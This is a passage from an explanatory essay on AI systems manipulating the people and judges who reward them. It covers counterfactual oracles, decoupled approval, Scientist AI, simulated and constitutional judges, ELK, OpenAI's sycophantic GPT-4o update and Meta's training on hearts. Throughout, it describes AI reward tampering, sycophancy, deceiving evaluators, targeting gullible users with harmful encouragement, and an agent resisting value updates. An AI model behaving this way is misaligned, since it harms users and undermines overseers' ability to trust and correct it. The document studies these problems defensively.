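where I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning one whose expected score is highest when the forecaster reports the expected value of F. A common choice is S = −(F − o)². If m is the expected value of F given an erasure, the oracle's expected reward is

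P(E) × E[−(F − o)² | E] = −P(E) × [Var(F | E) + (m − o)²]

The random device fixes P(E). The oracle can't affect m or the variance either, because both describe only cases where nobody has read its answer. The oracle controls only the last term, which is zero when o = m, so its best answer is the expected value of F when nobody reads the answer.

The oracle gets no reward for persuading its readers to release it, because its chance of reward has ended before they see the answer. If it were rewarded for answers that people read, both m and the variance could depend on o, and the oracle could improve its score by pushing F towards a value that is easy to predict.

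The proof assumes that the oracle cannot manipulate the automatic scoring system and that it cares only about its reward for the current question.

### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the design with a small neural network that forecasts the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecast, the companies earn 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. A published forecast affects investors and customers, so the profit becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, this gives:

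| Published forecast | Profit that follows |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| 6 | 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 |
| 7.8 | 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 8.88 |
| 10.5 | 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5 |

The network learned only from erased forecasts. It learned to forecast 6 for this company, and its error on erased forecasts fell to zero. Its error on published forecasts stayed above zero because publishing a forecast of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8.

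The only forecast that stays correct after publication is 10.5, the solution to x = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6x. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would settle on that number, raising the company's profit by 4.5. The counterfactual oracle also raises the profit, by 1.8, but gets no reward for doing so.

This network could affect the companies only through a simple formula, so the experiment illustrates the mathematics but doesn't test whether a capable oracle would avoid manipulating its readers.

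People sometimes need a forecast that ignores its own effect. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that they can then stop from coming true. An engineer wants to know whether a dam will fail if nobody receives a warning. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published warnings might phrase them so that nobody acts on them.

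### What erasure costs

The oracle learns only from answers that are erased. At an erasure rate of 1%, about one answer in 100 is scored, so getting 10,000 scored answers would take about a million questions. A higher rate speeds up learning but leaves people with fewer answers to use. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow several questions to share one erasure. Each erasure then yields more scores, but the average is still only about one score per 100 questions.

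Developers must also be able to check the answers automatically. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment even when the answer is erased. This requirement excludes most advice. An oracle could forecast what Alice will eat next month if left alone, but nobody can measure how well a meal plan works if she never sees it.

For questions that need human judgment, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a *low-bandwidth oracle*. People read all its answers, but it can only choose from a short list of answers they believe to be safe. For example, people looking for a promising research project could fund the oracle's choice and a random one, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. Their assessment could be entirely subjective. The short list limits how the oracle can influence its judges, but they have again read its answer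 and acted on it.

Another problem arises if people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. Suppose they do this for the company above, and the second oracle publishes a forecast of 6. The company then earns 7.8 even though the first oracle's answer stayed hidden, so the first oracle learns to forecast 7.8. People wanted to know what would happen without either forecast, E(F | E₁, E₂), but the first oracle is rewarded for predicting what happens when its own is hidden, E(F | E₁).

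Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy, a rule against asking again, is hard to enforce if other people have their own forecasting systems. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) concludes that ignoring the effects of one's own prediction is probably not enough, because a prediction can also have indirect effects through other AI systems. The paper's stricter solution is to predict a world without any powerful AI systems.

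Holtman's version of the oracle does not need to discard any real answers. It chooses the answer that would best predict events in an imagined world where people always see a blank screen, then shows that answer to real people. Its records contain no blank screens to learn from, so Holtman suggests using past cases in which people received an answer to an unrelated question. That answer would have given them as little information about the present question as a blank screen.

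*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also considers asking a system to assume that its output is deleted immediately. If the system's training data rules that scenario out, the probability it has to estimate is undefined, and any answer would seem valid. Erasing some outputs at random prevents this by making the scenario sometimes happen.

### Asking about one action and taking another

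Forecasts can be scored automatically because events eventually supply the right answer, but most tasks need a judge. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) keeps a human judge but separates the action the agent takes from the action the judge scores.

At each step, the agent asks a person how good an action would be, including its long-term consequences. Since the score already covers those consequences, the agent maximises only the person's approval at the current step, and gains nothing by making the person easier to please later. But it may still tamper with the current score. Suppose it can press a button that adds 10 to any score the person gives. An ordinary agent gets feedback on the action it has just taken, so pressing the button earns a high score.

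The person could prevent this by scoring each proposed action before the agent carries it out, but would then have to supervise every step in real time. *Decoupled approval* has a similar effect without making the agent wait for a score. The agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one and asks the person to score the other. Only that score changes the policy.

Suppose that working deserves a score of 1 and pressing the button deserves 0, and that the agent currently chooses each half the time:

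| Action carried out | Score when asked about working | Score when asked about pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
| Press the button | 11 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 5 |

An ordinary agent is always scored on the action it took, so it gets 1 for working and 10 for pressing the button, and it learns to press. The decoupled agent learns from each action's average score. The button raises both averages by 5, so working keeps its true one-point advantage.

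Uesato and colleagues prove the general result for *policy gradients*, a standard training method that makes high-scoring actions more likely. Let k be the action the agent asks about, δ(s, k) the person's true approval of it in state s, and c the amount that tampering adds. The average update to the policy is

E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k | s)]

Here ∇log π(k | s) is the direction in which to adjust the policy to make k more likely. The last term splits into a product because the agent draws its two actions independently. The second factor is zero because the action probabilities always add up to 1. The average update is therefore the same as it would be without tampering.

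In REALab's simulated three-dimensional world, standard agents learned to tamper with their feedback, while decoupled agents avoided tampering and still performed the task well. The approval came from a program that always gave accurate scores, not from human judges. In a version based on Q-learning, the agent can still end up tampering if developers leave out a correction for how often it asks about each action.

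The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score whichever action the agent asks about. Cheering somebody up might come close to this, because a person in a good mood may rate everything more highly. Persuasion usually raises some scores more than others. Suppose pressing the button instead convinces the person that pressing buttons is excellent, and so adds 10 only to scores for pressing. The averages become 1 for working and 5 for pressing, so the decoupled agent learns to press. Similarly, if Alice's assistant persuades her that fast food is harmless, she will approve more of burgers but not of salads.

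Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption doesn't cover many realistic kinds of tampering. Any method must assume some limit on tampering, because no agent could learn if tampering replaced every score with the same number. Decoupling also can't stop a chatbot's answer from swaying the rater who reads it, even if no user receives that answer.

### Keeping consequences out of training

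Developers can also finish training before anyone acts on the system's outputs. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for the Predictor, the central part of a design called Scientist AI. The Predictor takes a question and returns a probability. It is trained to match the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability obtained by updating starting beliefs (the prior) on a fixed collection of data. The data separates observed facts from claims, so "a doctor wrote that the treatment works" does not count as "the treatment works". This is meant to stop the Predictor from learning to repeat what people say or to tell them what they want to hear.

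Training must not reward or select a Predictor based on what happens when people use its answers. This rules out RLHF, which rewards outputs for their effect on evaluators. Developers also cannot release several versions and keep the most accurate one, because a version could become more accurate by influencing the events it predicts. They may still record events that follow a release and use them as ordinary data for a later Predictor. The Predictor can also answer questions about the effects of its own answers, as long as those effects never determine its reward.

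Bengio and colleagues turn this into a mathematical condition called *consequence-invariance*. An invariant Predictor must give a question and its relabelled version the same probability, for every relabelling of future events that changes neither the past nor the prior probabilities.

In one example, a number moves one step left or right along a line at each turn. If the published forecast gives a chance of moving right between 25% and 75%, that becomes the actual chance. Any forecast in this range is therefore accurate, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one over another. A Predictor could drive the number towards 5 by forecasting a 75% chance of a move to the right whenever the number is below 5 and a 25% chance whenever it is above 5.

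Swapping left and right around 0 is one of the permitted relabellings. An invariant Predictor that pushes the number right when it is at −3 must therefore push it left equally hard when it is at 3. Steering towards 5 would require pushing right from both places, so the condition rules it out. It still allows steering towards 0, because the swap leaves 0 where it is.

The paper proves that the exact Bayesian posterior is invariant. A trained Predictor will only approximate it, so the main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous one:

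P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group the possible Predictors by training error. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training has favoured any Predictor. C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R and C are small, though the theorem does not show this. Their reason is that serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Such patterns should be rare by chance, and nothing in training directly favours them. This is plausible, but nobody has measured R or C for a real system. The paper sets out what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve, but gives no finished method for it. Bengio and colleagues also concede that consequence-invariance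 is hard to verify from a system's behaviour. The paper's guarantee does not cover honest mistakes, misuse or several Predictors that affect one another.

### Does an unread forecast describe the wrong world?

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to asking what would happen if nobody learned the answer. People who ask a question intend to read the reply, so the assumption is false. If an investor reads a forecast of 6 and then sees a profit of 7.8, the forecast was accurate only for a world in which nobody read it. Heitzig directs the objection at earlier Scientist AI proposals, but it applies equally to the counterfactual oracle.

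The objection holds for people who want to know what will actually happen. It matters less for the engineer, who wants to know what would happen without a warning. It also doesn't weaken the safety argument for erasure, because Armstrong and O'Rourke knowingly accept less accurate published forecasts to remove the incentive to manipulate readers.

Bengio and colleagues' 2026 design already takes readers into account. A published forecast q should satisfy

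q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

Here q is the Predictor's probability for event y in context x, and "do" means that the calculation treats publishing q as an action that can change what happens. The same condition gives 10.5 for the company's profit. Other questions have several solutions. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and investors will see the answer. Announcing 10%, 80% or 90% would make that the true probability, though 80% is unstable. An oracle that picks one of the three sets her chance of success using a criterion that her question didn't specify.

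Bengio and colleagues give this choice to a separate layer of software, which follows written criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the answer with the lowest predicted risk of harm. Heitzig would remove the choice by having the oracle report a set of values. Let f(C) be the probability of success if the oracle announces the set C, and let f(∅) be the probability if it declines to answer. The oracle reports the smallest set for which

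C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}

A reader may take any part C′ of the announced set as the answer, and the set contains exactly the probabilities that result from these choices. Heitzig proves that a smallest such set always exists and is never empty. If the announcement does not affect the outcome, the set contains only the ordinary probability.

If the oracle may report only unbroken ranges, its answer can be easy to calculate from a sequence of values. The first value is what would happen if the oracle declined to answer, and each later value is what would happen if it announced the previous one. For the company, after rescaling its profits to fit between 0 and 1, the sequence is 6, 7.8, 8.88 and so on towards 10.5. The oracle would report "between 6 and 10.5", which runs from the counterfactual oracle's forecast to the self-consistent one.

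Heitzig's proof of this shortcut requires that outcomes change smoothly with the announced value and never fall as it rises. It also requires that announcing a range never produce an outcome beyond those that its individual values would produce.

The startup example shows the limits of the proposal. If the oracle gives no answer, the chance of success is 40%, and repeated announcements starting from that figure lower it to 10%. In Heitzig's numerical version, the smallest set runs from about 10% to 26%, with scattered points up to 40%. This set excludes both optimistic forecasts that would have come true. A variant that includes every self-fulfilling forecast gives a range of 10% to 90%, which is too wide to be much use to the founder.

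Someone still has to choose between these rules, but they can do so before anyone asks a question, which leaves the oracle no choice to exploit. The oracle also still influences people. In the numerical example, announcing the full range leads to about a 41% chance of success.

Heitzig suggests training a network to predict f and using a fixed search procedure to find the set. The network would earn reward only for accuracy, as long as its training signal did not depend on which set the search selected. The proofs are for a given f, and nobody has tested the proposal with a trained network. The network would have to predict how people would react to many possible announcements, but developers would see the reaction to only one. Heitzig leaves open how the network could learn about the others.

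## Can a model of unaffected people do the judging?

Erasing outputs at random doesn't help with a diet or a course of therapy, because somebody has to judge the result. A program could judge it instead of users by predicting what they would say. As long as the program learned from people before the agent acted, the agent couldn't raise its score by flattering or frightening them.

### Asking a model of the present person

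Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, divides the work between two systems. One only observes, recording how people interact with each other, their surroundings and many AI companions, each of which talks to one person and never to another companion. It learns a model of the world, including the people in it, from this record. Hibbard proves that this system gains nothing by reporting a false model, because its score depends only on how well the model fits a record that is already complete.

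The other system acts. For each option, it predicts the future that would follow and asks the modelled people to rate that future between 0 and 1. Hibbard begins with a formula that asks each person as they would be in that future:

score = average rating of the future by people *as they would be then*

An agent could raise this score by altering people. Hibbard illustrates the danger with an AI that operates on a man's brain so that he will reward it whether or not it helps him. The repair changes one term:

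score = average rating of the future by people *as they are now*

To calculate the second score, the program connects two copies of the model, one set to the present and the other to the predicted future. The simulated person from the present explores the future through simulated sights and sounds, then rates it. As under initial scoring, converting the real Bob would not help the agent, because only the present Bob's rating counts. The average covers only people who exist when the agent starts work, so the agent gains nothing by creating new people who are easier to please.

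This improves on initial scoring in one respect. The present Charlie can look at a future in which his assistant has frightened him into drinking more water, and rate it low because he dislikes seeing himself so anxious. However, the model person sees only a short stretch at the end of each predicted future, so may miss how people came to be the way they are.

The proposal requires a model that can answer as any particular person would, and enough computing power to question it about an enormous number of possible futures. It also requires close observation of everyone's life, and Hibbard calls the design "collectivist and intrusive". Finally, it assumes that the companions don't change people during the observation period. Hibbard argues that the companions are much less dangerous than a system that understands a whole society, because each deals with only one person, but Alice's assistant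 also dealt with only one person. If the companions do change people, the model will learn the preferences of people whom AI has already affected.

### Judges who have had time to think

A model of the present Nadia knows no more about friendship than she does. *Indirect normativity* tries to avoid this limitation by defining an AI's goal as whatever somebody would value under ideal conditions. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a one-line version:

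U(w) = how good I would judge world w to be, after an idealised process of reflection

Christiano (2012) tried to make such a definition precise in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. His definition starts with a mathematical model of one person's brain and places that person in a hypothetical environment with vast computing resources. The AI's goal is whatever the person eventually decides it should be. The calculation only defines the goal, so nobody has to run it, and the AI acts on its best guess about the result.

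The result is a mathematical fact, like the millionth digit of the square root of two, so the AI cannot change it by acting on real people. But the AI's behaviour could still influence the hypothetical person if they try to work out what the AI would do and let the answer affect their decision.

Christiano claimed only that this was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that does not "obviously lead to terrible consequences", and he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. Someone who deliberates for a very long time in an artificial world might reach worse conclusions than they would in ordinary life, and an AI might be unable to predict those conclusions. Even specifying the person is difficult. In an earlier post, *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011), Christiano warned that if the universe follows simple deterministic laws, the shortest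 program that reproduces a person's behaviour may describe the whole universe, and so provide no information about that person in particular.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposes judges who live more ordinary lives. People today evaluate only what happens to them over the next day or so, and choose whom they trust to judge what comes after. By default, they choose a slightly later version of themselves, who chooses the next judge, and so on, until someone is wise enough to evaluate the distant future. Meanwhile, the AI keeps people safe and preserves their options. *How is ARC planning to use ELK* describes the aim as giving people the time, space and safety to work out what they want.

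The judge of a possible future must not be one of the people living in it. Otherwise the AI could get a good evaluation by making those people easy to satisfy, which might be much simpler than protecting their interests. People in one possible future therefore evaluate another, which they learn about by questioning the AI. According to the report, this basic idea will probably work, but the judges may have different preferences from everyone in the future they are judging. They might also favour whichever history led to their own existence.

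Questioning the AI helps only if it answers honestly, and the report is mainly about how hard that is to ensure. Its main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI may know that a thief has taken the diamond and tampered with the camera. But if developers trained it on answers that people judged correct, it may have learned to report what someone watching the camera would believe. A judge who relied on those answers would then approve of an empty vault, even if the judge's values were perfectly protected.

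Safe conditions for deliberation are also hard to define. The report gives the example of air that would drive people mad too gradually for anyone to notice. If most of the atmospheres the AI considers would have this effect, it might conclude that madness is the normal result of careful thought and that sane people are the exception. The report suggests giving extra weight to conditions similar to the ones people are adapted to. It rejects the rule that whatever would happen by default is safest, because other AI systems might manipulate people in the default case too. The same problem applies to any counterfactual evaluator whose default includes other companies' products.

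### How closely can software imitate a person?

Language models can already imitate specific people to some extent. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also completed surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later, they answered the same questions again. In the latest version of the study, the researchers give Claude Opus 5.5 information about each person and ask it to answer as that person would. The main test uses 150 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family.

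| Method of prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0% |
| Everyone gives the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic details | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

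Age, sex, race and politics predicted a person's answers only about as well as assuming that everybody agrees with the majority. The interview and surveys together closed two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of guessing the majority's answer and the person's own consistency.

People often cite an earlier result from this project as "85% accuracy", but *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) explains that the simulations reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as those people reproduced their own. That scale is generous, because giving everyone the majority's answer would score about 75% on the current figures (59.3% accuracy, divided by the 79.5% accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers).

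The simulations did worse at predicting what people do. In the economic games, adding interviews and surveys to demographic details did not make them more accurate. The simulated players also stayed too close to the choices that would earn them the most money. A judge with this fault might give too much weight to money when evaluating outcomes. Simulated people also differed from one another less than real people do, and reacted too strongly to experimental treatments. Richer information roughly halved these distortions.

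A judge of new outcomes mostly faces questions that nobody has asked before. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested a system that predicts how whole groups will answer. It got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model. The study also compared the predicted spread of answers with the real one, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. The system had an advantage on familiar kinds of question, but on new ones its error was 0.047, compared with 0.037 and 0.033 for two other systems. All three errors are small.

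Researchers have begun to use simulated people as judges. *Conditional Endorsement* uses them to evaluate Canada's national AI strategy from the viewpoints of adults with different skills. This may help find objections that the strategy's authors missed. Using such ratings as an agent's reward would be more demanding, because the agent would look for ways to raise them.

### Judges that apply a written standard

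Developers can have a language model score outputs against a written standard instead of having it imitate a person. Anthropic's *constitutional AI*, introduced in 2022, trains reward models partly on judgments of this kind. If developers reset the judge after each conversation, an agent can't spend months making it easier to please, as it could with Alice.

The agent can still mislead such a judge with a false report, or include arguments in its output that sway how the judge interprets the standard. If developers replace the language model, the new one may apply the same text differently, but if they never replace it, its interpretation will become outdated along with the text.

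Park and colleagues compared simulations with the people they simulated, but a judge that applies a rule should be compared with people who have read the rule carefully and applied it to cases that the developers set aside. Those people may disagree among themselves. Even a sensible rule such as "Respect the user's considered wishes" does not settle whether Alice's earlier or later instructions are the considered ones. The poor results from demographic details also suggest that a judge without detailed information about a person would predict that person's particular wishes poorly. Written standards are therefore better suited to requirements meant for everybody, such as a ban on lying, than to questions about what kind of life Nadia would want.

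### Searching for the judge's mistakes

A judge that is accurate on average can still be a poor target for optimisation. Suppose that every plan an agent considers is worth exactly 5, and that the judge's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The agent chooses whichever plan receives the highest score:

| Plans considered | Expected score of the chosen plan | True value |
|---|---|---|
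| 10 | 6.5 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 8.2 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 | 5 |

The judge is equally accurate in all three rows, but a more thorough search finds larger mistakes. If the plans differed in value, the search would also find some better ones, but it would still tend to choose plans that the judge overrated. The same overoptimisation affects a frozen reward model. Accuracy on a survey does not measure this effect, because researchers choose survey questions without looking for the ones that the simulation gets most wrong.

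Hibbard expects that averaging over many people will filter out inconsistencies in their individual ratings. Averaging does reduce independent errors, and with 1,000 simulated people the standard deviation in this example would fall from 1 to about 0.03. But it doesn't reduce errors that all the simulated people share, and one language model that plays everybody is likely to produce many of these. Park and colleagues found that even with interviews and surveys, about half of the bias in average answers remained. Their finding about exaggerated reactions is also worrying, since an agent could look for whatever feature of an outcome triggers the strongest simulated reaction.

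Developers could use several judges with different training and reject any plan that one of them considers dangerous. *Eliciting latent knowledge* similarly recommends detecting tampering by training a variety of systems to answer questions about what happened, and treating an action as a problem if any of them reports tampering. A dangerous plan would then have to exploit a mistake that all the judges make. Such a mistake is harder to find, but finding one is still possible if the judges learned from similar data.

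### The same behaviour fits opposite preferences

A model could predict everything a person does and still leave it unclear what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, separate behaviour into two parts: a reward function R, which represents what somebody wants, and a *planner* p, which turns wants into actions. Observers see only the resulting policy,

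π = p(R)

If Alice orders a burger, she might want one. She might also want a salad and have a planner that gives in to temptation. At least three absurd explanations fit everything she ever does:

| How Alice chooses | What she wants |
|---|---|
| She takes the action she values most at that moment | Whatever she does is worth 1, and anything else is worth 0 |
| She takes the action she values least at that moment | Whatever she does is worth −1, and anything else is worth 0 |
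| She acts the same way regardless of what she wants | Everything is worth 0 |

More observation wouldn't help us choose between these, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows exactly what Alice would do in every situation. An agent can't protect itself by choosing a cautious policy either, because whatever it does, some reward function consistent with Alice's behaviour makes its loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

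Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't resolve this ambiguity. The three absurd explanations are among the shortest, since each needs little more than a description of Alice's behaviour. A sensible explanation, such as "she wants to be healthy but gives in when she is tired", also has to describe her weaknesses. Reversing both her wants and her planner gives another, about equally simple explanation in which she wants the opposite. The argument depends on measuring simplicity in a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has defined precisely.

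Developers therefore need assumptions about which behaviour counts as a mistake, and they cannot get these from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann don't think this makes the task hopeless, because people often agree about when somebody is being irrational and so must already share some such assumptions.

Hibbard's design avoids part of the problem by asking modelled people for ratings, so the agent doesn't have to infer what they want from their everyday choices. But giving a rating is also behaviour. Hibbard describes experiments in which men chose between photographs of two women, and researchers sometimes handed them the one they had rejected. Many of the men readily explained why they had preferred it. A perfect model of one of these men would reproduce that explanation. Treating his ratings as his preferences therefore assumes that he knows what he wants when he gives them.

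### Checking the judge after people have changed

A model of present-day people goes out of date as people's values change. Hibbard asks whether anyone would want today's world run according to the prejudices of earlier centuries, and concludes that the agent must relearn people's values periodically. Each update would include any changes the agent had caused, as with a refreshed reward model. An agent that plans for the update might also try to prevent it, which is partly why Hibbard proposes a more elaborate design later in his book.

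Even the first model of a person may be built after chatbots have influenced them. Someone who has used a chatbot for a year before a two-hour interview describes what they want after that year. Developers could tell a simulation to answer as the person would have answered without chatbots, but the transcript doesn't show what those answers would have been. Interviews from before chatbots became common avoid this problem, but they can't include people's opinions of products and habits that did not yet exist.

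Park and colleagues could check their simulations by asking the participants the same questions. Once people have used an agent for some time, this test becomes ambiguous. Suppose a model of Alice, built before she had an assistant, rates a month of fast food at 0.2, while the real Alice now rates it at 0.8. Either the model was wrong or the assistant has changed her. Agreement between the two ratings would be reassuring only if developers had not updated the model with her recent answers.

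Before release, developers can test the simulated judge on answers kept out of its training. They can also ask real people about the outcomes it scores highest, since an agent would exploit its mistakes there. Anyone who examines those outcomes has seen something the agent selected, so developers would need new people for the next round. Another test is whether a model built from old interviews predicts the answers that people who never used the system give years later. This checks whether the model accounts for how people change over time, but it requires that some people remain unaffected.

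No such test exists for the judges of indirect normativity, because nobody has deliberated under the conditions Christiano describes. The early judges in the chain in *Eliciting latent knowledge* are easier to check, because developers could predict whom a person will trust tomorrow and then ask that person the next day. But the later judges, who would decide about the distant future, would exist only in the AI's predictions.

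## What changes when paid raters replace users as the source of reward?

Developers can hire people the agent never affected instead of simulating them. An *outside rater*, usually working under contract, scores answers written for somebody else. *In-product feedback* comes from users, through a thumbs up, a heart reaction or a return visit the next day.

### Two ways to collect a verdict

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to plan a week of meals. If the developer relies on in-product feedback, Alice is the only judge, and she probably won't react to the plan. Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a message to give it a heart, but *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports that only about 0.1% of messages receive one.

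A developer that uses outside raters sends Alice's request, or one like it, to someone who works from written guidelines. The rater typically compares two possible plans and picks the better one.

| | In-product feedback | Outside rating |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | The few users who choose to react | Contractors or crowdworkers |
| What they see | One answer, in their own conversation | The request and usually two or more answers |
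| When they judge | Usually straight after reading | Later, as a separate task |
| Cost to the developer | Almost nothing per verdict | Payment for the work |
| What the judge gains | More answers of the kind they liked | Usually the same pay whichever answer wins |

Alice knows things that a rater has to guess: whether she is trying to lose weight or save money, that she hates fish, and, by the end of the week, whether she cooked any of the meals. The Meta researchers similarly argue for user feedback because annotators who follow guidelines may not share the varied goals of real users. But a heart Alice gives on Monday can't reflect how the week turned out. Williams and colleagues point out that users may approve of an answer whose harm appears only later.

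The rater has other advantages. They aren't the one being flattered when the assistant tells Alice how disciplined she is, they haven't spent six months confiding in it, and they aren't craving fast food tonight. They may therefore notice that the plan ignores Alice's original request when Alice would rather overlook this.

In terms of arrows, outside rating removes the direct route through Alice's state of mind but can leave an indirect one:

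```
in-product:  answer → Alice's wants, beliefs and mood → her reaction → reward
outside:     answer → transcript → rater's judgment → reward
leak:        answer → Alice's wants, beliefs and mood → her next message → transcript
```

The leak matters when raters read long conversations. If Alice writes that she has stopped worrying and feels wonderful, a rater may take this as evidence that the assistant helped her. Developers could hide her later messages, but the rater would then lose some of the best evidence of whether the advice worked.

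### The GPT-4o update

*Sycophancy* is excessive agreement or flattery. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

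In an invented example, a frank answer scores 5 on the main signal and 3 on thumbs feedback, while a flattering answer scores 4 and 6. If thumbs feedback has weight w, the totals are 5 + 3w and 4 + 6w. The flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds one third, even though the main signal is unchanged.

OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used for release decisions measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which compares how different groups of users respond to different versions of a product. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

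Users' approval was therefore both part of the reward and a reason to release the model. If users reward flattery, testing whether users like the model will not reveal the problem. The expert testers, whose ratings had not been used to train the model, came closest to noticing it.

The rollout began on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

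OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. It still described user feedback as critical to its decisions and did not say it would stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

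In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help with flattery that people later regret. It would not help with Bob, because turning him into a conspiracy theorist lowers reward at first and raises it only over a longer horizon. A user who comes to depend on the assistant might also report high satisfaction for years.

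OpenAI's account is good evidence that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users can contribute to sycophancy in a real product. It does not show how much they contributed, because several things changed at once and OpenAI did not publish a comparison without the ratings.

### What happened when Meta trained on hearts

The Meta researchers did vary the user signal separately. They trained a reward model on one million examples to predict whether an answer would receive a heart. Because hearts are rare, they raised the share of answers with hearts in this data to 10%. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, changing only the weight on predicted hearts. Two other reward models, trained on annotators' comparisons, scored helpfulness and safety, and the weights on those scores stayed fixed at 0.7 and 0.3.

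| Weight on hearts | Hearts from real users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The researchers randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The 28% increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

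The tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but answers stayed about the same length. The chatbot also learned to say goodbye, because people often give a heart as they end a conversation, which made messages with "bye" twice as likely to receive one in the training data. With the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye at every turn to somebody who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

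In tests on ten earlier chatbots, the heart model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the real rate of hearts from users. However, developers had not trained any of these chatbots directly for hearts, and training a chatbot to score well on the heart model favours answers that the model overrates. The researchers suggest that a stronger heart model or stricter limits during training might reduce the repeated goodbyes. Even a perfect prediction of hearts would not measure usefulness, because people often give hearts to end a conversation warmly.

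Users also tend not to react warmly when a chatbot refuses a request, so the heart model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. Filtering the training data helped only slightly, and the researchers relied on the annotators' safety model to counteract the bias.

The researchers chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to remain active in their second week. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of first-day answers that received hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. This correlation may not be causal, since people who already like a product may both give more hearts and stay longer. Staying is also an ambiguous sign of benefit, because people may return either because the product helps them or because they have come to depend on it.

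### Finding the users who are easy to please

A chatbot that knows something about its users can treat some differently from others. Williams and colleagues tested this in simulated therapy conversations with users tempted by harmful behaviour such as drug use. Most users rated sound advice highly, but a minority, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, gave high ratings when it encouraged the harmful behaviour. Even when this minority made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them while behaving well with everyone else. This happened whether or not the chatbot was told that these users were gullible.

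It may seem that the other 98% should outvote them. Suppose that sound advice earns 1 point from most users and 0 from the minority, and that encouragement earns the reverse:

| The chatbot's policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 0.02 |
| Give everyone sound advice | 0.98 |
| Encourage the minority and advise the rest | 1.00 |

The majority protects the minority if the chatbot can't tell the groups apart. Otherwise, each group's ratings determine how the chatbot treats that group, however small it is.

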